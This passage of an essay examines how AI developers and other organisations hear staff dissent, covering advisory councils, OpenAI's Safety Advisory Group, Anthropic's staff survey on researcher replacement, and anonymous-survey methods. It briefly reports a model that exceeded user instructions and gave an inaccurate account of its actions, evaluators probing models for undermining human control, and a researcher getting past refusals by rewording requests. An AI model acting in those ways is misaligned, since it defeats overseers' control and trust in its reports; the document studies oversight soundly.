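Secrecy also protects leaders. In 1974 the diplomat Thomas Boyatt used the Dissent Channel to criticise the policy America had followed before that year's coup and invasion in Cyprus. When a committee of Congress demanded his memo, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger argued that handing it over would be unfair to diplomats who had written in confidence. He persuaded the committee to accept a text that mixed Boyatt's words with other material. The State Department released the memo more than thirty years later, after losing a lawsuit. Boyatt had chosen not to leak it because he thought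 a leak would turn management against later dissenters, and he wrote that the decision had haunted him since.

The nuclear regulator leaves more of this choice to the dissenter, who can ask it to publish the case file with or without their name. Management then decides what to withhold. This seems fairer than keeping every case secret, because some dissenters want the public to know what they said, while others would never have written if they had expected the public to read it.

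Dissenters are hard to keep anonymous when there are few of them. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes an internal study of retaliation at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Renee Pedersen, who had run both of the agency's dissent procedures for years, carried out the study. When Lochbaum, a nuclear safety campaigner, asked for a copy, the NRC withheld passages that drew on dissenters' survey answers, to protect their privacy. Staff filed only a few formal dissenting opinions a year, so colleagues might well have guessed who had written what. But the redactions also hid evidence about how the agency treated dissenters.

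### Being heard without having influence

People often value being asked for their opinion even when they have no power over the outcome. Harju and colleagues cite field experiments in Indian garment factories, by Adhvaryu, Molina, Nyshadham and others, and in Chinese manufacturing. In these experiments, anonymous surveys and similar ways of giving workers a voice made them more satisfied with their jobs and less likely to quit. The Finnish law gave staff a more formal voice and had no clear effect on quitting. Finnish workers already had shop-floor representatives and strong unions, so another channel may have mattered less to them.

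Some people come to resent being consulted. American workers in the 1920s complained that their councils were powerless, and diplomats who receive empty replies doubt that anyone is listening.

Both reactions can be right, partly because employees learn from what happens after each survey. Suppose an employee thinks it equally likely that leadership takes staff surveys seriously or ignores them. If leadership is serious, each survey has a 30% chance of leading to a change she can see; otherwise it has none. After one survey with no visible change, she should put the chance that leadership is serious at 41%, and after five such surveys, at 14%. An experiment that follows workers for a few months after a first survey could therefore find them grateful, while a survey of people who have answered the same questions for years could find them cynical. Leadership could slow this loss of trust by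 explaining why it rejected a suggestion, if the explanation addresses what staff said.

An employee can also underestimate the effect of her dissent, as a case at USAID suggests. José Garzón, a foreign service officer, used the agency's dissent channel in 2013 to object that it employed too few Hispanic staff, and felt that his dissent had "bounced like a dead cat". But Donald Steinberg, then one of the agency's leaders, told POGO that it had changed its hiring standards in response. The agency had been rejecting applicants without a master's degree, and it found that this excluded a disproportionate share of minority candidates.

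Filling in a survey can make workers feel better even if no manager reads it, so high satisfaction and low turnover are weak evidence that leadership has learned anything from staff. A company could test this by asking executives to write down what they expect staff to say before they see the answers. If they predict that 10% of staff are worried about a release and the survey finds 40%, they have learned something, even if all the worried employees are unhappy with how the company listens.

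## Advisory councils and internal safety groups at AI developers

AI developers take advice from councils of outsiders and from groups of their own staff. Outside advisers usually have other jobs, so they can resign and explain why without ending their careers, but they see only what the company shows them. Members of internal safety groups see test results before a launch but depend on the company for pay and promotion.

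### Google's council of 2019

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members it had picked to discuss ethical questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They were to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

More than two thousand employees signed an open letter asking Google to remove one member, Kay Coles James, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

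The council never gave advice, so nobody can tell how Google would have treated it. The case is more informative about collective letters. Leadership responded to the employees' letter within days, although the employees had no formal say over who advised the company. The employees published the letter themselves, so nobody had to leak it.

But Google could easily grant this request, since the council had not met and cancelling it delayed no product. A petition with two thousand signatures against a launch might have achieved much less. It is also doubtful that staff should be able to reject advisers they dislike, because a council whose members all share the staff's views would tell leadership little that it can't already hear from staff.

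### Axon's Taser drones

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The company consulted the board about products it was still considering, and the board published reports. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon publicly agreed.

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small pilot in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. The case for the pilot was serious, because an officer with such a drone might not need to fire a gun. The majority knew that Axon could go ahead anyway, so the board also discussed what controls the pilot would need. It had also begun work on a public report.

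On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. The plan went well beyond the pilot that the board had rejected, and members had pleaded with the company not to announce it. Within days, nine members, a majority of the board, had resigned, and Axon had paused the project.

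The board easily passed the first two tests of a channel, because its members said what they thought and Axon's leaders knew the result of the vote before they acted. The leaders went ahead despite the vote but backed down once the dispute became public. The resignations probably contributed, although others also criticized the plan heavily.

The public would probably have learned of the vote even if nobody had resigned, because the board was preparing its report. By then, however, the company might have spent months developing the drones. Resigning drew attention to the objection immediately, but it meant the nine members could no longer examine Axon's next product before the public saw it.

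### OpenAI's well-being council and "adult mode"

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a council of outside specialists in how technology affects emotions and mental health. The company wanted the council to advise it, pose questions, and help work out how people of any age can use AI healthily. OpenAI had already consulted many of the members informally, for example while developing parental controls.

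Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that he had not told employees beforehand and that the timing caused frustration inside the company. If the council was meant to inform such decisions, it had no chance to formally consider this one before Altman announced it.

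All eight members warned OpenAI against the feature, which became known as "adult mode", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would gain access to the feature. One member pointed to people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI continued to develop the feature.

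OpenAI could test the warning about minors before launch. Engadget reports that the company's age-verification technology was at one point mistaking about 12% of underage users for adults, which would have let them into adult mode. The warning about dependence was harder to test, because an unhealthy attachment may take months to develop.

OpenAI planned to launch adult mode in the first quarter of 2026, but postponed it in early March and then put it on hold indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), citing a Financial Times report, attributes the decision to pushback from staff and investors. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The product still had no launch date in early September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

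The council may have contributed to the hold, since OpenAI now wanted to study the danger that council members had described. But the company had other reasons to stop. Investors thought the commercial gain was small relative to the risk, and engineers had trouble training models on sexual content because earlier training had taught the models to avoid it. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that the company explained the hold as part of a shift to other products. Any of these reasons might have been enough without the council.

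The council's members dissented unanimously. The public learned of this only because a newspaper found out, whereas Axon's board was writing its own report. If a council cannot publish its advice, its disagreements become public only through leaks or resignations.

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, also opposed adult mode, and the company dismissed her in January 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*, OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that the decision was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that the dismissal followed a leave of absence.

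These accounts do not establish why OpenAI dismissed her. An executive who opposes a product can also mistreat a colleague, and a company can use a complaint as a pretext. Her colleagues, who may not know the reason either, could reasonably become more careful about raising concerns. Even if the dismissal was justified, OpenAI would struggle to reassure them without revealing details of a personnel case. The council's members risked less by objecting, because OpenAI could remove them from the council but not from their main jobs.

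### The Safety Advisory Group

At OpenAI, decisions about catastrophic risks go through an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group makes recommendations, leadership decides, and the board can reverse leadership's decision. Under the 2025 framework, leadership also chooses the group's members and chair. Members serve renewable one-year terms, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs.

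The framework presents short terms as a way to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping some experienced members. Short terms also let a chief executive replace a troublesome member when the year ends, without dismissing anyone. A member who wants to stay may therefore soften her objections, even if leadership has never punished anyone for objecting.

Before a launch, the group receives a report on the model's capabilities, with the results of automated tests and "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results". The researcher from the opening section, who worried about patient rewording, could reach the group through this report. If her colleagues include her observation, the group can recommend a deeper investigation, which might involve outside experts. If they leave it out and the model scores below the thresholds, the group may conclude that nothing more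 is necessary.

The group also aims to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible when a narrow fix would work, but a member who thinks the tests miss a whole class of attacks has no narrow fix to propose and may hesitate to recommend a long delay.

For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for deploying the model, with redactions where necessary. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so a launch the group opposed could look the same from outside as one it supported. Employees can find out what the group recommended by requesting a summary. If leadership overruled the group, the public would therefore probably hear about it from an employee.

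The board's Safety and Security Committee is in a better position than the public, but it learns about evaluations largely from the people it oversees. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair and provides for company leadership to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can demand further reports, but its members need a reason to suspect a disagreement before they ask about one. OpenAI could solve this with little effort by sending every recommendation from the group straight to the committee.

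Later documents describe the group's role more loosely. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every covered launch, although leadership may decide without it. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable. The group's recommendations inform this record "as available and appropriate". Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. An executive could cite either phrase to justify bypassing the group, though neither proves that anyone has done so.

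The group also reviews proposed changes to the standards it applies and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the danger thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. When OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, it still linked to the 2025 version of the framework.

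A company that revises a safety threshold just as a model reaches it makes it harder for anyone, including members of its safety group, to object that a launch breaks the rules. Rewriting the rules does not necessarily weaken them. OpenAI said it was tightening its safeguards, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

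The group also depends on other staff to test models and write the reports it reads. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, the group may receive the same kinds of report from people with less time to look for problems.

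In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of a new model after safety tests found that it could exceed a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). The cancellation is good evidence that leadership responds to some internal warnings, but weaker evidence that it responds to dissent, because test results are much easier to verify than a researcher's judgement, and executives may have agreed about this model from the start.

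### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic used staff comments differently under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since replaced. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy. Both were part of management, so staff advice was no more binding than at OpenAI.

Anthropic committed to sharing summaries of its capability and safeguard reports with staff, whereas OpenAI's employees have to request summaries. Employees can't request a summary of a report they don't know exists, and requesting one just before a controversial launch may attract attention. A smaller group of Anthropic employees would see nearly complete versions of the reports so that they could point out technical problems.

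The company also planned to ask staff and outside experts for comments. In ordinary cases, these could arrive after the launch decision, too late to affect that launch but still useful for improving the company's methods for the next model. The policy described comments before the decision as likely only for high-stakes issues.

If the two executives chose to deploy, they were to send their decision, the capability report and the comments to the board before going ahead. The same documents went to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors. Directors could then read employees' objections without having to ask whether there were any. The arrangement worked only if staff wrote candidly even though the chief executive would read their comments.

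Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has several internal councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles, and its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends precautions against risks from very capable systems. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached a danger threshold could go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had judged the safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the risks are acceptable.

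Google DeepMind gives examples of councils that can, on paper, veto a launch, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot do. But senior managers lead these councils, so the power to refuse may stay with people who also want the launch. The councils deliberate in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model was approved unanimously or by a single vote.

### Outside assessors with access to staff

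In November 2026 OpenAI announced an arrangement that combines some features of outside councils and internal groups. Four research organisations would examine its unreleased models and safeguards, with some access to its staff. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes its largest commitment, which was to have six of its people work within OpenAI for four months. They would look for signs that models try to undermine human control, including when OpenAI's staff are using the models.

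These assessors don't depend on OpenAI for promotion, and they should see far more than a council that meets a few times a year. But in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the assessing teams and choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and many researchers complained that this arrangement offered much less.

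OpenAI has legitimate reasons for some limits, such as protecting its models from theft. Choosing the interviewees is harder to justify if the assessment is partly meant to find out what staff believe. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers think a safeguard is inadequate, and an assessor interviews ten. If she picks them at random, she has about a 90% chance of meeting at least one of the 20. If managers pick them, she may meet none, even if every interviewee answers honestly.

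*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms of the assessor Apollo's disclosure agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two planned reports, but it may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

Stricter terms apply to what employees say. Apollo can publish information from conversations with them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumours and OpenAI from false accusations. It also means that an employee's doubt about a safeguard may never be published, since a doubt is hard to prove and OpenAI has little reason to confirm it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

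## Staff surveys: getting truthful answers to risky questions

A survey can reach far more employees than an outside assessor has time to interview, and it can count their doubts without revealing who has them. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys as one way around employees' self-censorship. But people also censor themselves in surveys. If half of the employees who think a release is unsafe answer that it is safe (preference falsification), leadership will learn of only half of the concern.

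### Why employees may doubt that a survey is anonymous

Answers to background questions can identify people even without their names. If a company with 1,000 employees asks for each person's department (ten options), office (three), grade (five), length of service (four) and sex (two), there are 1,200 possible combinations, and many employees will have one that nobody else shares.

A company can hide the results for small groups, but readers may be able to recover them by subtraction. Suppose a department of twelve has one team of eight and one of four, and the company reports only on groups of at least five. If the report shows four worried people in the department and none in the team of eight, readers can work out that everyone in the team of four is worried.

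Written comments are riskier still. A manager who has read someone's messages for two years may recognise her favourite phrases.

Survey technology may also identify respondents. A system that sends reminders only to people who haven't answered has to track who has. Employees may also suspect that their employer can see what they type on a company laptop. AIWI asks anyone who opens its own staff survey on a work device to switch to a personal one first.

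Leadership can reveal a survey answer simply by acting on it. If a chief executive orders new tests the week after a survey, the team lead may well guess who asked for them. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) count this as a kind of leak in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, and consider leaks inevitable even in a well-run organisation.

A company can reduce some of these risks by asking fewer background questions. It can also design the survey so that a leaked answer proves little.

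### Letting a coin answer

Randomised response, which the statistician Warner proposed in 1965, gives each respondent an innocent explanation for a risky answer. In one version, each researcher flips a coin before answering "Do you think the next release is unsafe?" She says yes if it lands heads, whatever she thinks, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody else sees the coin, so the person running the survey can't tell whether she said yes because she thinks the release is unsafe or because the coin landed heads.

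The company can still estimate how many people are worried. Out of 100 researchers, about 50 will get heads and say yes. If 62 say yes in total, about 12 of those must have come from the 50 who got tails and answered honestly, and 12 out of 50 is 24%. In general:

true share = (share who say yes − 0.5) / 0.5

The protection is incomplete. If 24 of the 100 are worried, all 24 say yes, and so do 38 colleagues who are not worried, because of their coin flips. A yes therefore raises the chance that the person is worried from 24% to 39%. That is probably too weak a basis for punishing anyone, though a suspicious manager might disagree.

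This protection makes the estimate less precise. Half of the answers contain no information, and dividing by 0.5 doubles any error in the share who say yes. The table gives the 95% margin of error when the true share is 24% and the respondents are a random sample from a much larger staff.

| Respondents | Asked directly | With the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | ±20 points | ±45 points |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±19 points |
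| 500 | ±4 points | ±9 points |

With 18 respondents, the company would learn only that between none and about two-thirds of its staff are worried. Even if the company had exactly 100 researchers and all of them answered, which would eliminate sampling error, the coin flips alone would still produce a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

A company could instead use a die, asking people to say yes regardless on a one or a two and to answer truthfully on any other roll. With 100 respondents, this cuts the margin of error from 19 points to about 15. But 49% of those who say yes are actually worried, so a yes reveals more about the person who gave it.

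The coin flip also works only if people follow the instructions. A researcher who isn't worried and gets heads has to say that the release is unsafe, which she may not want on any record. Suppose one in five of those who get heads says no anyway. The share who say yes falls from 62% to 52%, and the estimated share who are worried falls from 24% to 4%. If slightly more people disobeyed, the estimate would be negative.

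Boudreau and colleagues cite research by Chuang and others, who found that people often ignore the instructions and give the safest answer. Repeating the survey makes this problem worse. As fewer unworried people say yes, a yes becomes stronger evidence of real worry, so the next survey is riskier for anyone who follows the instructions.

### Hiding an answer in a list

A list experiment estimates how many staff hold a view that is risky to admit, without asking anyone about that view on its own. The company randomly splits its staff into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and each person reports only how many are true of them. The other group does the same with those three statements plus "I think the next release is unsafe". If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.74, about 24% of staff think the release is unsafe, because only the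 extra statement should make the averages differ.

Nobody has to flip a coin or say anything untrue, which makes the method easier to accept. But it needs even more respondents than the coin-flip method does. If people's counts typically differ from the average by about 0.9, then in a survey of 100 employees, split into two groups of 50, the estimate would have a margin of error of roughly 35 percentage points.

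A respondent also loses her protection if all three harmless statements are true of her, because an honest answer of four then reveals that she is worried. She may say three instead, which would lead the company to underestimate how many staff are worried. Choosing harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person makes this less likely.

It doesn't help with people who deliberately give a low number. Boudreau and colleagues report that disobedience is a serious problem in list experiments as well. They also say the method could stop working in an organisation that uses it repeatedly, because managers could tell employees to agree with the smallest plausible number of statements.

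### The experiment in Bangladeshi garment factories

Boudreau and colleagues wanted a method that would still work when employees answered the same kind of survey repeatedly. They used what they call hard garbling, in which the survey system, rather than the respondent, adds the false answers. A yes stays a yes, but the system changes one in five noes to yes. Workers who answer no can't undo this, so the recorded yeses will include people with nothing to report, even if every frightened worker answers no.

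They tested it with a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh that employed more than 25,000 people and wanted to know how its managers treated them. Interviewers phoned workers from two of its factories outside working hours, and 2,245 took part, 63% of those they tried to reach. The interviewers asked whether the worker's supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed her in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to answer directly and others to answer with garbling, which the interviewers explained to them first.

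| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points (45%) |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points (290%) |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points (271%) |

These increases exclude the false yeses, which the researchers remove by subtracting 0.2 from the share of recorded yeses and dividing by 0.8. If 26% of recorded answers are yes, for example, the estimate is 7.5%. Garbling therefore roughly quadrupled the number of workers willing to report physical or sexual harassment, so a company relying on direct questions would have missed most of the cases its workers were prepared to reveal.

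The team also tried two gentler ways of reassuring people. Some interviewers first chatted with the worker about family and hobbies, and some left out the questions about her team and supervisor. Neither had a clear effect, which suggests that companies can't count on getting candid answers merely by deleting a few background questions.

When the interviewers explained garbling, they told workers, "Our system is set up so that it's safe to report an issue". The researchers examine the possibility that some workers trusted this assurance without understanding how garbling works. Their analysis also assumes that nobody invents harassment. That seems reasonable where complaining is shameful and dangerous, but less so in a survey about a product launch, where an employee who wants a delay for other reasons could claim to think the model is unsafe.

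In the factories, the interviewer heard each worker's real answer, so garbling protected workers only from people who might see the records later. Garbling also requires respondents to trust that the system actually changes some answers. Boudreau and colleagues think a coin may be better for a single survey by an organisation that respondents don't know, because respondents control the coin themselves. Researchers at an AI developer would understand the arithmetic of garbling, but they might ask to see the code that changes the answers.

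A small company would also benefit from fixing in advance how many people's answers count as yes whatever they say, as the experiment did. The researchers arranged the workers in order and marked two of every ten. Suppose a company surveys all 100 of its researchers and five are worried. If the system decides separately for each person whether to change a no to a yes, the estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points. If it marks exactly 20 people in advance, the margin falls to about 2 points, because the only remaining uncertainty is how many of the five worried people are among the 20.

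However, fixing the number of automatic answers weakens the protection. If exactly two answers in a group of ten are automatic and three come back as yes, at least one person really has a complaint. In a group that small, colleagues may start guessing who it is.

The garbled answers also showed that, among teams with enough data, about 40% had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, but only 8% of those teams had two or more. A company that waited for two people to complain about the same supervisor would have ignored nearly all of these cases. Safety concerns may follow a similar pattern, since one tester may be the only person who has tried a particular attack. A manager who sees a single worried answer in a team of ten could easily dismiss it.

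The company can learn from a garbled survey that far more people are worried than have said so, but it can't learn what that tester found. Any recorded yes may be automatic, so the company doesn't know whom to ask for details. Leadership still needs another way to hear people's reasons.

### Anthropic's survey about replacing its researchers

Anthropic uses much simpler staff surveys, but one of them is important to its model evaluations. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, extra safeguards apply once a model reaches the AI R&D-4 threshold, which means it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The worry is that such a model could speed up AI research so much that the company couldn't assess the risks in time. Anthropic already included an internal survey in its evaluations of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

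By February 2026 the survey had become the main evidence. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, the model did so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic decided that it had not, based "primarily" on the opinions of 16 technical staff.

Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether the model was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. The company then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.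 In the end, none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

Contacting them made sense because several had given answers that seemed to contradict each other, such as calling the model a likely replacement while doubting that it could handle a week-long task even with human help. Misunderstood questions produce bad data, and a conversation can clear up the misunderstanding.

But Anthropic describes no similar conversations with the other eleven. If two of them had misread the question the other way and in fact thought the model could replace a researcher, nobody would have found out. Following up only on the alarming answers can reduce their number but can't increase it.

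The follow-up also shows that Anthropic could link answers to people, so the survey was at best confidential, not anonymous. Staff who take the next one will know that the people running it may contact them about an unusual answer, and they may prefer to avoid even a friendly conversation.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied on the same survey. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought that reporting fifteen people below 50% and one without a direct answer would be more accurate, and expected Anthropic to correct the risk report.

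The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 had privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%. A company deciding whether a model is dangerous would want to distinguish these cases. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The wording may also have pushed people towards low answers. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter safeguards at stake, and began with a statement that it was one of the main inputs to the decision on whether to apply them. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor problem and recommended more neutral wording.

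Staff may also be wrong about what a model can do, and even perfect anonymity wouldn't correct that. METR's trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity made it sceptical of people's judgements about AI's effect on their own work. In Anthropic's survey, respondents' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all clearly answered no, as many as 17% of the whole staff might have answered yes. Anthropic made the sample more balanced by including people from outside the group of heavy users it had relied on before, since heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. The company can reach more people, as it did when it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for a study of how they use Claude.

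A bigger sample would also help protect respondents. With only 16 people, using coin flips to mask individual answers would have produced a margin of error of more than 45 points, too wide for the results to be useful. A company that wants honest answers to a risky question therefore has to survey many more people than it would for a harmless one.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, wrote "Yikes" about Anthropic's decision to go ahead based on a staff survey, though he thought other companies' systems were worse. A wrong answer would have had limited consequences in this case, because crossing the threshold would have required a level of security that Anthropic already had and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic decided to publish a report on that risk anyway because it was unsure about the threshold. METR agreed that the risk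 of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it based its confidence largely on other evidence, including months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

Anthropic again included internal survey results in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. One of the 18 participants thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers, and in September it judged that Mythos 5.1 remained "well below" them. These conclusions don't show how many employees would dispute them, so publishing employees' answers is useful even when the survey is small.

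### AIWI's survey of six companies

Employees may be more candid with an outsider than with their employer. In 2026, AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI industry whistleblowers, invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer an anonymous survey. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels are available. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and plans to publish a report.

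The core survey takes five minutes, and an optional second part takes ten. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about which company they work for. AIWI promises not to record IP addresses and stores contact details separately from the answers. Anyone who wants to talk can also book an encrypted interview under an email alias.

These precautions make it hard to know who is answering. A journalist, a competitor or a student could claim to work at OpenAI, and a few impostors can skew a small survey. If 10 of 100 real employees say they fear retaliation and 10 impostors say the same, the result rises from 10% to 18%.

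To catch impostors, AIWI recruits through channels that give some indication of who is responding, asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, looks for contradictory responses, and monitors how people move through the survey. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors "metadata on survey completion". The first promise may refer only to data that could identify someone, but a clearer explanation would help people decide whether to trust the survey.

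Better checks on identity tend to weaken anonymity. A question that only OpenAI staff can answer confirms that the respondent works there, even if she skipped the question about her employer. A question that only the safety team can answer would narrow down her identity further. Verifying employment through a company email address would keep out almost all impostors, but it would probably also deter many of the employees with the most to report.

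AIWI also can't choose a random sample, because it has no list of staff. Respondents may be the employees who have a grievance or who already trust an organisation that campaigns for whistleblowers. Transformer reports that one leading AI company apparently threatened to retaliate against AIWI, which could deter cautious employees from responding. If 30% of respondents said they had kept quiet about a danger, that wouldn't show that 30% of staff at the six companies had done so. The survey can still uncover obstacles that companies don't know about, and a few detailed answers from real employees may be enough for that.

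AIWI has promised not to compare or rank the companies. This removes one motive for employees to flatter or attack their employer, and it avoids comparisons that a self-selected sample couldn't support. But it also means the survey won't publicly embarrass a company where many respondents are afraid to speak, so that company has less reason to change.

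## Internal reporting lines: how they work and whether they help

A survey can show leadership that 24% of its researchers are worried, but not what any of them found. An employee who uses a reporting line can hand over her evidence. With the launch nine days away, the researcher from the opening section, who got past a model's refusals by patiently rewording her requests, might use one if her manager had listened to her and changed nothing.

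### What happens to a report

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of January 2026 describes internal reporting in more detail than anything else an AI developer has published. OpenAI prefers that employees raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings, because judging them takes a lot of context. An employee who is uncomfortable with that, or who thinks the issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. OpenAI introduced the line in April 2024 and keeps it open around the clock (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can use it anonymously, and Compliance can send them questions through it without learning who they are.

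Some concerns never get reported. AIWI's *AI Companies* describes interviews with current and former insiders at several frontier developers, a large share of whom did not know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system. At least one former insider said that managers automatically found out when an employee had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. If so, taking the training could make an employee look like a future whistleblower.

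Once a report arrives, someone has to classify it. OpenAI distinguishes misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional breach of its AI policies, from an "AI Safety Concern", which is any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include weak safeguards and gaps in red-teaming (testers' deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The researcher's worry falls into this second category, and she doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule.

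But the procedure for her safety concern is weaker than the one for misconduct. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and promises an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. An investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved. For a safety concern, Compliance consults experts and tells the reporter when the review is over. The policy sets no deadline for this review, and OpenAI says it isn't a formal investigation. The launch is nine days away, so the researcher could easily hear back after it.

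Whether a problem counts as misconduct or a safety concern depends partly on intent. If a team skips a test that OpenAI's safety framework requires, that is misconduct if the team did it deliberately, but probably a safety concern if the team forgot. An employee who notices the missing test usually can't tell which it was, so whoever sorts the reports may have to guess at the team's motives before anyone has investigated.

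The reviewers of a safety concern also check only whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with sufficient information. If so, they can close the case without answering the researcher's broader question of whether the model is safe. This division of labour is sensible, since a compliance officer is unlikely to judge a model better than the safety team can. But the researcher thinks the right people are relying on the wrong tests. Her best argument is that they lack sufficient information, because nobody has shown them what happens when a user keeps rewording a request.

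If the reviewers agree with her, they may take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate", but she can't require them to. Misconduct findings also go through management, because the investigator discusses them with partners such as HR and then agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager".

The last step is to check whether the reporter has suffered for speaking up. OpenAI says it may do this 30 to 45 days after closing certain misconduct cases, such as harassment. It makes no similar offer to people who raise safety concerns, although they can report retaliation themselves. A check after 45 days would also miss later retaliation, such as a poor bonus six months on. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gave none of the nine AI companies it rated any points for monitoring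 retaliation for at least a year after an investigation.

OpenAI defines retaliation broadly enough to include deliberately isolating someone. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", as any workable definition must, but a manager who wanted to punish a researcher would probably describe the punishment as one of those.

### Whom the investigator works for

Everyone who handles an internal report works for the company. This often does no harm, because a company that learns of faked test results, for example, has good reason to find out who faked them. It is a problem when the report could expose the company to a lawsuit or concerns the executives the investigator reports to.

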